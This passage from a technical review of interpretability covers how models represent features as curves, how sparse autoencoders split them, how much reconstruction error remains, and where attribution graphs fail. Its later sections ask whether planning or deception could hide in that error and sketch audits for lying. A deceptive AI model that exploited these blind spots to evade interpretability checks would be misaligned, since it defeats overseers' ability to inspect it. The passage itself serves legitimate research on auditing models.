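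A feature can therefore fail to be a direction in two ways. It may trace a curve inside a small subspace, in which case a few weighted sums recover its coordinates and a little further calculation gives its value. Or there may be no such subspace, and then no linear readout can recover the feature, however many directions it uses. Most of the evidence from language models is for curves inside subspaces.

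(Even a feature that lies along a direction may be hard to read with a weighted sum, as the previous section explained. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a layer can nevertheless store exponentially many features relative to its neurons, and leave them easy for later layers to read, if few enough are active at once.)

### Days and months on a circle

Engels and colleagues first needed a way to distinguish a two-dimensional feature from a pair of one-dimensional features. They called a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent (latitude and longitude might be an example) or into parts that never occur together (such as dog breeds). A circle is irreducible because, however it is turned, a point's horizontal position leaves only two possibilities for its vertical position. Real data never fits the definition perfectly,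 so the researchers scored how close each candidate came.

To find candidates, they grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shape of the result. In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle. Two others did the same for the months and the years of the twentieth century. The day, month and year groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on the combined score. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger open model. So the SAEs preserved the circles, though no single latent contained one.

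A model may represent days and months as circles without using those circles, so the researchers looked for a task that would use them. They gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", 49 for days and 144 for months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the day prompts and 125 of the month prompts right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, although it has the same circles.

They then changed the starting day inside Mistral and Llama by moving its representation to another point on the circle and setting the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from another prompt. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, where no real day lies, and in Mistral the angle largely determined the answer. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" fell slightly towards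 Sunday, so the circle also represents times between days.

In one comparison, a group of SAE latents seems to have picked out something more robust than a supervised probe did. At layer 8 of Mistral, interventions in the latents' plane shifted the model's scores towards the new answer by 2.01 on average, slightly less than the 2.58 for interventions using the probe. But when the researchers applied both planes from layer 8 at layer 6, the SAE's plane still shifted the scores by 2.32, while the probe's had almost no effect.

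The search found few other interpretable shapes. Engels and colleagues could not tell whether such features are rare, whether they usually have more than two dimensions, or whether their method of grouping latents missed them.

### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of a curved representation, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. Much of the text that models train on has lines of a fixed width, so a model has to predict where they break. It receives tokens rather than characters, so it must count the characters in the current line, work out the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word will fit.

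The researchers used a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that reads several layers together, with 10 million latents. Ten of the latents tracked the number of characters so far. Each responded to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges overlapped and widened as the count rose. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve, and six dimensions accounted for 95% of its variance.

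The model uses this curve. Deleting the six-dimensional subspace substantially worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the six coordinates with those for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), even though the model stores the count along a curve. The probe presumably used one direction in which the curve keeps rising, so its fit did not reflect how the curve twists in the others. Someone who relied on the probe alone would have wrongly concluded that the model stores the count along a line.

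The twisting matters because an attention head compares two representations by multiplying them. If the character count and the line width were each represented by a single number, the score for 40 characters on a line of 50 would be a multiple of 40 × 50. It would rise whenever either number rose, regardless of how close the line was to its end. If both numbers lie along a circle, the head can rotate one circle by a fixed angle so that the score is highest when the count is a little below the width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do essentially this with the two curves. These heads usually come in sets of about three, each with a different offset, and together they give a precise estimate of the characters remaining. In the model's late layers, that estimate and the length of the next word lie in roughly perpendicular subspaces, so a single flat boundary can separate words that fit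 from words that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues began with probes but made no progress, partly because they were probing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They learned what to look for from an attribution graph built from dictionary latents. The latents were still hard to interpret, because dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks and the passages that activated them didn't make clear how they differed. The latents' roles became clear only when the researchers ran them on artificial text with known line widths. Gurnee and colleagues call the added difficulty of a true but needlessly complicated description a "complexity tax".

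T-Tech's *Chasing the counting manifold in open LLMs* studies the same line-wrapping task in open models. It also finds latents whose responses rise and fall over a range of positions, and reports that automatically written labels often miss their role in counting. So when a dictionary splits a curve across several latents, a reader who relies on the labels may also fail to recognise what those latents do.

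### Moving a model along its curves

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for curves in a wider range of concepts. They used activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for nine concepts, including colours, dates, ages, temperatures and the political slant of a text. Days again formed a circle, years formed a helix, and colours formed a bowl-shaped surface with hue varying around it.

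For five of the concepts, they tested whether position on the shape affects what the model writes. For temperature, they divided the range into bands and averaged the activations in each. They then moved the model's activation from one average towards the next in small steps and tracked the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order.

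This supports the idea that models represent continuous quantities as continuous shapes. It is weaker evidence for curvature, because the researchers' own table of shapes lists temperature and age as lines, and the original hypothesis already predicts smooth steering along a straight line. Days, years and colours are better evidence of curvature. Bhalla and her co-workers describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope, because nobody has established that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

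### The onion, which no direction can read

The clearest example of a representation that is not linear at all comes from much smaller networks of an older design. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one token at a time and keep everything they remember in one vector. The networks had to read up to nine random symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them. Networks with vectors of 48 to 1,024 numbers all learned to do this, with 95% to 100% accuracy.

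They expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace, so replacing the contents of one subspace would change only one symbol in the output. This worked 100% of the time in the largest networks but never in networks with a hidden state of 48 or 64 numbers. Looking for subspaces that hold pairs of neighbouring symbols helped with the medium-sized networks but not with the smallest.

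The small networks use one direction for each symbol, whatever its position, and represent the position by magnitude. Suppose the first symbol has strength 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01. The sequence A, B, C then becomes

h = 1 × a + 0.1 × b + 0.01 × c

where a, b and c are the directions for the three symbols. A weighted sum cannot report which symbol came second, because anything that responds to the second symbol responds ten times as strongly to the first. The network gets around this by working in order. It outputs the strongest symbol, receives that symbol back as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves the second symbol as the strongest. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations.

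They changed single symbols by adding the difference between two learned symbol vectors, scaled for the chosen position. This worked 87% of the time in the networks with 64 numbers. It also worked about 95% of the time in the two largest networks, which have separate subspaces, so the success of this intervention alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion. The probes give stronger evidence. In the networks with 64 numbers, neither linear probes nor small neural networks that read the whole sequence at once could decode it, but a probe that peeled off one symbol at a time got nearly everything right.

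Csordás and colleagues did not train an SAE on these networks, but the arithmetic from the previous section suggests that, with a penalty weight λ of 0.1, a latent would lower the loss only if it removed an error longer than 0.05. The dictionary would then find A, understate B by half, and omit C. A reader would also learn the symbols from the list of latents but not their order, unless they knew that the strengths encode it.

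If large language models store anything important this way, a dictionary could miss it completely. Olah wrote that if representations are not linear in the mathematical sense, it is "back to the drawing board" for much of the field. But language models may not use onion representations, which suit sequences that the network reads back in a fixed order and appeared only when the network was short of space. Csordás and colleagues suspect that language models face similar pressure, because they store an enormous number of features in a relatively small residual stream. That seems plausible, but they did not test it on transformers.

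### What an SAE does with a circle

Circles and helices are therefore the more pressing problem for dictionaries of language models. Let a model represent the day of the week as a point on a circle of radius one, and let the SAE use just one latent for each point. With eight evenly spaced latents, a point halfway between two of them is 22.5 degrees from each. The nearer latent can rebuild only the part of the point that lies along its own direction, which leaves a squared error of sin²(22.5°), or about 0.15. Averaged over the whole circle, with n latents, the error is

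½ − (n / 4π) × sin(2π / n)

which is 5% of the variance for eight latents. Doubling the number of latents cuts the error to roughly a quarter, but it never reaches zero.

If the SAE can use two latents for each point, four fixed latents pointing right, up, left and down can reconstruct the whole circle exactly. For a point at 30 degrees, the right-hand latent fires at 0.87 and the upward one at 0.5, and a ReLU encoder can compute both strengths exactly. Adding more latents cannot improve the reconstruction, but it can lower the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength. For this point the total is 1.37, but it would be 1 if there were a latent at exactly 30 degrees.

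| Evenly spaced latents | Variance left over with one active | Average total strength with two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 1.27 |
| 8 | 5.0% | 1.05 |
| 16 | 1.3% | 1.01 |
| 32 | 0.3% | 1.00 |

(The last column uses the best possible strengths. With more than four latents, a ReLU encoder can only approximate them.)

Tiling means covering a curve with latents that each respond to one stretch of it. With one active latent, an accurate reconstruction requires tiling. With two, tiling is optional but still lowers the penalty slightly. The model's circle is the same in every row of the table, so the number and width of the latents reflect the SAE's settings at least as much as anything in the model.

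Neither dictionary has a single latent for "day of the week". The tiled dictionary has latents for Monday, Tuesday and perhaps late on Tuesday. The dictionary with four latents is more compact but harder to label, because each latent fires over half the circle and its strength can be interpreted only alongside the strengths of the others.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues generalize this. They treat an activation as a sum of points, each from a different shape, and describe three ways the latents can divide up any one of those shapes. In *capture*, a fixed group of latents, no larger than the number of dimensions the shape occupies, reconstructs every point on the shape. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own stretch of the shape and rarely fires together with its neighbours. In *dilution*, several overlapping latents fire at each point, the set of active latents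 changes along the shape, and no compact group accounts for the whole shape.

They prove that capture is possible under fairly demanding conditions. Suppose a shape lies in k dimensions spanned by exactly k latents, and no two directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity with absolute value above 1/(2k − 1). Then, if the SAE's reconstruction error is small, an idealised search over the dictionary will rebuild the shape from those k latents with an error of a similar order.

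For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is one third, so every pair of latents must be at least about 70 degrees apart. For the six-dimensional counting curve, the limit is one eleventh, so they must be almost perpendicular. A tiled dictionary violates this condition. With eight latents around a circle, for example, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.71. The theorem also relies on a search that picks latents one at a time and can give them negative strengths. A real SAE computes all its strengths in one step and can't make them negative, which is why the circle example uses four latents instead of two. The result shows that some dictionary could capture a curve, but it gives little reason to expect training to produce one.

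To see what SAEs find in training, Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark in which the underlying shapes are known. It has 48 shapes, six versions each of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. They placed each shape at random in a 128-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding together points from four shapes. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on 2 million of these activations.

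The outcome depended on k, the number of latents the SAE may use on each input. When k was very small, the shapes shattered across latents that they shared with unrelated shapes. When k was large, many redundant latents fired at once and diluted the shapes. The SAE captured the shapes best near k = 4, and only a narrow range of k worked. This best value is surprisingly low, because four of these shapes together occupy about ten dimensions on average, and four active latents can't describe them fully. In a real model, different shapes occupy different numbers of dimensions, so no single k is likely to suit them all.

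The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1-8B did not achieve compact capture. The team used five designs, including the Matryoshka type, with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents, typically with 64 to 256 active at a time. For each shape, they added latents one by one and measured how much of the shape the chosen latents could rebuild. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents had passed the number of dimensions. This is dilution, and it appeared in SAEs that explained roughly 85% or more of the variance in the activations. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that a reader can see the shape.

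Some of the latents for years fire on years that share a last digit, while others carry information about the decade. Both patterns are sensible, but a person reading the label of either would not guess that the model has a smooth representation of historical time.

These results also explain some familiar complaints about SAEs. Steering with one latent is often brittle, which is expected on a curve because pushing far enough along any single direction leaves the curve. Two SAEs trained on the same data can also learn different latents. Bhalla and colleagues found this in their own SAEs, but when they compared only points on one known shape, the different dictionaries gave closely matching positions for each point, even though they described the shape with different latents.

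SpaDE, a design from Hindupur and colleagues, uses a dictionary of points instead of directions, and its latents respond to distance from these learned reference points. It did well on clusters that ordinary SAEs could not isolate, but those clusters never overlapped. Bhalla and colleagues prove that this approach fails when a model adds shapes together. Suppose an activation is the sum of a day from one circle and a month from a second circle at right angles to the first, both of radius one. A reference point that matches the activation stands for a combination such as "Tuesday in March", and it is at least one unit away from every point on the circle of days. The dictionary therefore covers the combinations with reference points and never separates the two circles.

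### Do common curves crowd out rare features?

Fragmentation would be worse if it also made the SAE miss other features. Each latent used to tile the calendar more finely is one the SAE can't use for something rarer. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked when training would lead an SAE to use latents for finer tiling instead of rarer features.

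Suppose the circle appears in 10% of inputs and λ is 0.1. Going from 8 latents to 16, with two active at a time, lowers the average total strength from 1.055 to 1.013. Each added latent therefore reduces the loss by about 0.0005 when the circle appears, or 0.00005 averaged over all inputs. A new latent for an ordinary feature of strength 1 reduces the loss by about 0.9, but only when that feature appears. The SAE should therefore tile the circle more finely rather than add a latent for a feature that appears in fewer than about one input in 17,000. Templeton and colleagues' rule for when a concept gets a latent concerns frequencies far below that.

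Michaud and colleagues make the argument general with two exponents. Let the frequency of the i-th most common feature fall as i^−(1+α), and let the loss on a feature with n latents fall as n^−β. If β is larger than α, tiling soon stops being worthwhile, and the number of features that the SAE discovers grows in proportion to its size. If β is smaller than α, the number discovered grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

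where N is the number of latents. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, ten times as many latents would find only five times as many features. A single common curve can be enough to cause trouble. In one simulation with β far below α, the most common feature was a curve and every other feature was an ordinary direction, and an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

It is unclear whether real dictionaries behave like this, because nobody knows the true values of α and β. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, they found a β of roughly 0.05. Their speculative estimates of α, based on how language models improve with size, range from 0.07 to 0.34. Taken at face value, these values suggest crowding out.

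The best argument against it is that features in real models vary in strength, while every point on a hollow sphere is the same distance from the centre. Engels and colleagues saw this variation in the days of the week, where the first component of the data was intensity and the whole shape looked more like a cone than a circle. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling after about two latents per dimension, which for a circle gives the same four latents as before. The encoder is probably part of the reason. A latent needs a high threshold to respond to only a narrow stretch of a circle, and a threshold that suits a strong signal will silence the latent on a weak one.

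Evidence from real models is mixed but mildly reassuring. If many latents were representing a few curves, many would point in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbour. Michaud and colleagues found few pairs that close in the Gemma Scope SAEs, and in the dictionary they examined more carefully, the extremely close pairs each included a latent that never fired. Gurnee and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes and found that they tiled the counting curve in nearly the same way, with no sign that larger dictionaries cut it into ever finer pieces. There was some other splitting, with certain latents specialising in counts on wide lines. However, the SAEs on Llama used many more than two latents per dimension for their shapes. So curves clearly use up some capacity, but there is no direct evidence yet that they stop a language model's SAE from finding rarer features.

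### Putting the pieces back together

Dictionary learning typically splits the curves that researchers have studied in language models across several latents. The information is still there, since the right group of latents can rebuild the shape. For standard SAEs, the splitting seems to result from the training loss, which rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction but not keeping a shape in one piece. A larger dictionary can divide the shape among more latents.

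The obvious fix is to describe groups of latents instead of single ones. This is easy if the researcher already knows which variable a group represents. If it is temperature, for example, they can write sentences that differ only in temperature, see which latents respond, and study those latents together. Finding groups without knowing the variable is harder. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar decoder directions, which worked for days of the week and months of the year. But similarity of direction is an unreliable guide, because two latents that capture a shape together may be perpendicular, and two that cover distant parts of it may point in quite different directions.

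Bhalla and colleagues use the pattern of which latents fire together. They record each latent as on (+1) or off (−1) and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

The h terms account for how often each latent fires. Each J measures how strongly two latents affect each other's chances of firing, after accounting for all the other latents. J is positive for captured shapes, because their latents fire together, and negative for shattered shapes, because one latent's firing makes its neighbours less likely to fire. Either pattern indicates that the latents belong together. The SAEs on Llama show dilution, which mixes the two signs and makes the group harder to find.

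On the synthetic benchmark, the method recovered the groups and their shapes well, most cleanly when about 8 to 16 latents were active. On Llama, Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity using nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure of how often latents fire together separated the three concepts best, while similarity of direction failed to separate them. This is a weak test, because it used only nine latents and the researchers had picked them with the help of labels. When applied without labels to one SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific writing.

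That last group is the most encouraging result for anyone worried about unfamiliar kinds of cognition, because grouping revealed something the researchers had not specified in advance. But the researchers call post-hoc grouping "a workaround, not a solution". It can't restore anything the dictionary has omitted. It would also help little with an onion, where the order of the symbols depends on small differences in strength, because the analysis reduces each latent to on or off and loses those differences.

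It also leaves the researcher to work out what a group represents. This is straightforward for temperatures and line lengths, because one can vary the quantity step by step in otherwise identical text and see how the activations change. It is much harder to write sentences in which a model's intention to mislead increases step by step.

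## What reconstructions of real models leave out

A patient reader may be able to reassemble a curve that a dictionary has split across many latents, but nobody can reassemble the part of an activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, or a part of the computation that it never describes. Both gaps are large in real language models. It is harder to tell whether the missing parts involve planning or deception, or are mostly noise.

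### The part of the error that may never shrink

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4, the largest with 16 million latents, and fitted a curve to the reconstruction error:

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

C is the compute used to train the SAE, as a fraction of GPT-4's training compute, and the error is a fraction of the variance in the activations. The formula gives an error of 24% for an SAE trained with a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, and about 15% for one trained with the same amount as GPT-4. No amount of compute would bring the error below 9%.

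If that constant is real, scaling up SAEs won't remove this part of the error. But it is extrapolated from SAEs that used a tiny fraction of GPT-4's compute, and over a limited range, an error that falls very slowly is hard to distinguish from one that levels off. Gao and colleagues speculated that the constant comes from parts of the activation with a denser structure than a few latents can describe, such as random noise, and a dictionary that leaves out noise hasn't missed any cognition.

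### Linear and nonlinear error

The constant term in the GPT-4 curve prompted Engels and colleagues to study what the error consists of. They took public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and tested how much of the error e = x − x̂ they could predict from the activation x by weighted sums alone. They fitted the best matrix B for this on 150,000 activations and checked it on 97,000 others. B divides the error in two:

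linear error = B x

nonlinear error = e − B x

An ordinary feature that the dictionary omits should end up mostly in the linear error. If the feature has strength f along a direction d, and d is nearly perpendicular to everything else in the activation x, then f is close to d·x. The missing piece, f d, is then close to (d·x) d, a linear function of x that B can represent.

About half of the error was linearly predictable, although the figure ranged from 15% to 72% between SAEs. The error's length was more predictable. A single weighted sum explained over 90% of its variance in the headline result, and 70% to 95% across SAEs. Large SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

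As the dictionaries widened, the linear error shrank, presumably because new latents picked up features that had been absent. At a fixed L0, the nonlinear error hardly changed in layer 12 of the smaller Gemma model and layer 20 of the larger one. Engels and colleagues extrapolated these trends to split the error into three parts: error from absent features that a wider dictionary would capture, linear error that would remain at any width, and nonlinear error.

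In some other layers, the nonlinear error did fall somewhat as the SAE got wider, and it also fell when more latents could be active at once. Allowing more active latents therefore helps where widening the SAE does not, though the resulting descriptions are harder to interpret.

A feature that lies along an ordinary direction can still produce nonlinear error. Suppose its latent fires only above a strength of 0.5, so the SAE reconstructs the feature perfectly at strength 1 and drops it completely at strength 0.4. The error is then 0 at strength 1 and 0.4 at strength 0.4, and no weighted sum of the activation's entries follows that pattern. Curved features, which a few latents can only approximate, could also contribute.

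The encoder does not seem to be the main source of the error. Engels and colleagues kept the learned directions but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a stronger search algorithm. The total error fell by 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear part barely changed.

They then trained a new SAE on each kind of error, using errors from an SAE where the two kinds were about equal in size. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, while the one trained on nonlinear error left 59% and had latents that were about five percentage points less interpretable. This suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer features that an SAE could learn. It may still contain some, because the new SAE explained about 41% of its variance with latents that were only slightly harder to interpret.

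Adding either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the amount restored. So the nonlinear error can't all be irrelevant noise, though these tests don't show what the model uses it for.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) adds some evidence that much of the linear error depends on the SAE's training data. It compares general-purpose SAEs for Gemma 2 with SAEs trained only on clinical text. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error on clinical text, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. An auditor with a particular worry could therefore miss less by training a dictionary on relevant text, but part of the error would probably remain even then.

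### How a score of 99.96% can hide a 33% error

Researchers usually summarise a reconstruction by the percentage of variance it explains. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that this can be badly misleading. Many language models produce a few enormous values at certain tokens, often the first one, which attract attention from later tokens. Because variance depends on squared size, these values can put nearly all of it along one direction. An SAE rebuilds that direction almost perfectly, so

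reported error ≈ (1 − w) × error in everything else

where w is that direction's share of the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, w is about 99.9%. Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance there while missing 33% of everything else.

Across the models tested, SAEs with 64 active latents missed between 12% and 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. These SAEs were trained on Wikipedia articles and were fairly small, with four latents per dimension, so larger ones would presumably do better. But the problem also affects Gemma Scope 2, the dictionaries Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 3 models, where the error outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the total error.

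Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. This cut the remaining error by 34% in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested, so most of the error has some other cause.

Even an accurate reconstruction score is weak evidence that the latents are the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common and most were rare, as in real text. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. If features for plans and lies are rare, an SAE could omit them without lowering its score much.

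### What the missing part costs the model

A more demanding test replaces the model's real activation with the reconstruction and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss rises by 0.1, the geometric average of the probabilities given to the correct tokens falls by about 10%. Delisle and Tan's remedy reduced the rise by up to 44% with the same number of active latents.

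How serious a rise in loss is depends on the comparison. Suppose that a model has a loss of 2.0, and that training it with a tenth of the compute would have given 2.2. Replacing the activation with zeros raises the loss to 12, and replacing it with the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 2.2. Researchers often report "loss recovered", which here is 98%, since the SAE avoids 9.8 points of the 10-point increase. But with the SAE inserted, the model does only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. This second comparison is more informative, because even a poor reconstruction can do much better than zeros.

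OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* reports that passing GPT-4's activations through an SAE reduced its performance to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute. That loss came from a single SAE at one layer, and tracing a computation through the model requires dictionaries at many layers.

This doesn't mean that the SAE missed 90% of GPT-4's concepts. Later training reduces loss only slightly, so a small error anywhere can correspond to a large drop in compute on this scale. Slight mistakes in the strengths of thousands of well-captured features could cause such a drop, and so could the complete omission of some difficult skill. These would matter very differently to an auditor, but the total loss isn't enough to tell them apart.

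*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) makes small adjustments to the language model, rather than the SAE, to make it work better with the SAE inserted. The adapted model may well be more interpretable, but someone auditing the original model would still be missing whatever the dictionary omitted from it.

Dictionaries that replace more of the model do more damage. The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model in *Circuit Tracing* had 10 million latents and left about 11.5% of the MLP outputs unexplained. When it replaced all the MLPs at once, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The test excluded the easiest cases by using only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, a transcoder with 30 million latents left 21.7% unexplained, even with 235 latents active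 on a typical token.

A lower reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee a better account of behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at the same place in a small Gemma 3 model. It measures how well the combined effects of individual latents account for the model's behaviour on tasks such as copying and subject-verb agreement. Mistakes about the direction of a combined effect were almost uncorrelated with reconstruction error (correlations between −0.11 and −0.01).

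### Testing whether a particular kind of cognition is in the error

A large error does not show that the error contains planning, deception or any other particular kind of cognition. A probe trained on the error might detect lies even when the dictionary has missed nothing that an auditor would care about. Reconstructions from the Gemma 2 SAEs, for example, are about 10% shorter than the real activations. If a dictionary has an excellent deception latent that fires at 90% of the right strength, the other 10% stays in the error as a faint but exact copy, which a probe may read easily.

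A better experiment would swap errors between two runs of the model on nearly identical prompts, where the model lies on one and tells the truth on the other. The experimenter would split the activation from each run into a reconstruction and an error, then give the truthful run the error from the lying run while keeping its own reconstruction. If the model then lies, the error carries something that the model uses for lying. Swapping the reconstructions instead would show how much the dictionary captured.

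Such an experiment needs controls. If errors from a different truthful run have the same effect, the result may just reflect general disruption. Repeating the swap with wider dictionaries would help to show whether they capture what the original dictionary missed. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in both the reconstruction and the error, so that swapping either one alone doesn't change its behaviour. Engels and colleagues' test of adding the error back is similar, but it averages over ordinary text, where the model presumably very rarely lies strategically.

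### Frozen attention and error nodes

Swapping errors can't reveal what is out of scope, and for transcoders that includes attention.

To draw an attribution graph for a prompt, the researchers behind *Circuit Tracing* replace the MLPs with the transcoder and copy the attention patterns from the original model's run. They hold these patterns fixed, along with the divisors that the model uses to normalise its activations. At every layer and token, they also add back whatever the transcoder got wrong. The result reproduces the original output exactly, and the influence of one latent on another becomes linear:

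input to a latent = sum of (strength of each earlier node × its fixed weight)

A node here can be an active latent, a token of the prompt, or an error node, which represents the transcoder's error at one layer and token. If a latent's input of 2.0 consists of 0.9 from one latent, 0.5 from another and 0.6 from an error node, a reader can trace the first two contributions further back. The error node has only outgoing arrows, so the remaining 0.6 can't be traced any further. Error nodes guarantee an exact match with the model's output, so the match doesn't show that the explanation is complete.

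(The trace might not have to stop there completely. In one layer of Gemma 2, Engels and colleagues could predict up to about 10% of an SAE's error from the reconstructions of the components just before it.)

Gaps in a reconstruction compound along a chain of steps. If 80% of the influence on each node comes from sources that a reader can identify, only about 51% can still be traced after three steps. *Circuit Tracing* reports a representative example in which the graph scores 0.80 for the share of input to important nodes that it accounts for, but 0.61 on a stricter measure that rewards complete explanations. With ordinary transcoders, which produce longer chains, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Multi-step reasoning is more exposed to this problem than simple association.

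Error nodes can also be concentrated where an auditor most needs an explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software that was written with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. The text was unlike most of the transcoder's training data, as many attempts to misuse a model are likely to be.

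Holding attention patterns fixed causes a different kind of failure. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph shows a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not why the model attended to that word, which is what needs explaining. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options without showing how the model identified the right option.

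The same condition applies to tools other than Anthropic's. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* recommends its transcoders for circuit analysis only if attention patterns are frozen or otherwise controlled, because the links between the transcoders' latents are linear only then.

Attribution graphs also leave out inactive latents, although their inactivity may explain the model's behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. Explaining why the model makes something up about a person requires knowing why those latents stayed off, but the graph shows them only if the researcher already suspects them and adds them. A graph could also omit the relevant latent if a model deceived someone by suppressing one that normally leads it to correct a false statement.

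Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were successes, and they stress that even those graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure is rough because they judged for themselves what was satisfying. But they were experts using tools they had built, and an auditor who finds nothing suspicious in one graph should remember that most graphs explained rather little.

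### Explaining where attention goes

Attention is out of scope for a transcoder, but not for dictionary learning in general. Kamath and colleagues explain attention with pairs of latents. Before a head decides how heavily one token should draw on another, it computes a score from the two activations:

score = qᵀ W k

Here q is the activation at the token that is looking, k is the activation at the token it may look at, and W is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. If an SAE describes q as a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … and k as b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + …, each plus an offset and an error, the score becomes a sum of terms such as

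a₁ b₂ (v₁ᵀ W v₂)

Each of these terms measures how much a latent at the first token and a latent at the second jointly raise or lower attention. With a hundred latents active at each token, a single head has 10,000 pairs, so the researchers sort the pairs by the size of their terms and read the largest.

In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that carried "Sally" forward responded partly to a match between latents for the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed those latents from the heads' input at "Sally", Haiku gave generic aunts' names. On the multiple-choice question, the heads generally attend to "correct answer" latents, and moving these latents to another option changed the model's choice.

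The case most relevant to deception is how the model checks whether a statement is true. Haiku has some attention heads that attend strongly when a thing and its stated property fit together, and others that attend when they clash. When asked whether a banana is yellow, it did not clearly work out the colour first and then compare it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the heads' input was enough to change the answer from yes to no. A dictionary for the MLP layers could represent the verdict but would miss the comparison, which happens in attention.

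Kamath and colleagues use an SAE on the residual stream at every layer because, with transcoders, one latent can influence another several layers later through any chain of attention heads, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the distance. However, this makes the steps through MLPs nonlinear. Their method can explain individual attention scores, but how much a head attends to a token depends on how that score compares with the scores of all the other tokens, and they have no automatic way to find the important reasons a head does not attend to a token. They also could not fully trace how the "correct answer" latents arise, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens. The method's explanations therefore still depend on how much the dictionary omits.

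*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method for finding the signals that make each attention head attend where it does. ACC++ analyzes the original model without building a replacement model, so a transcoder's errors don't affect its results.

### Does a transcoder compute things the way the model does?

A transcoder could reproduce every MLP output on its training text and still compute those outputs by a different method than the MLP does. The difference would show up when the activations change, so researchers test for it by perturbing them.

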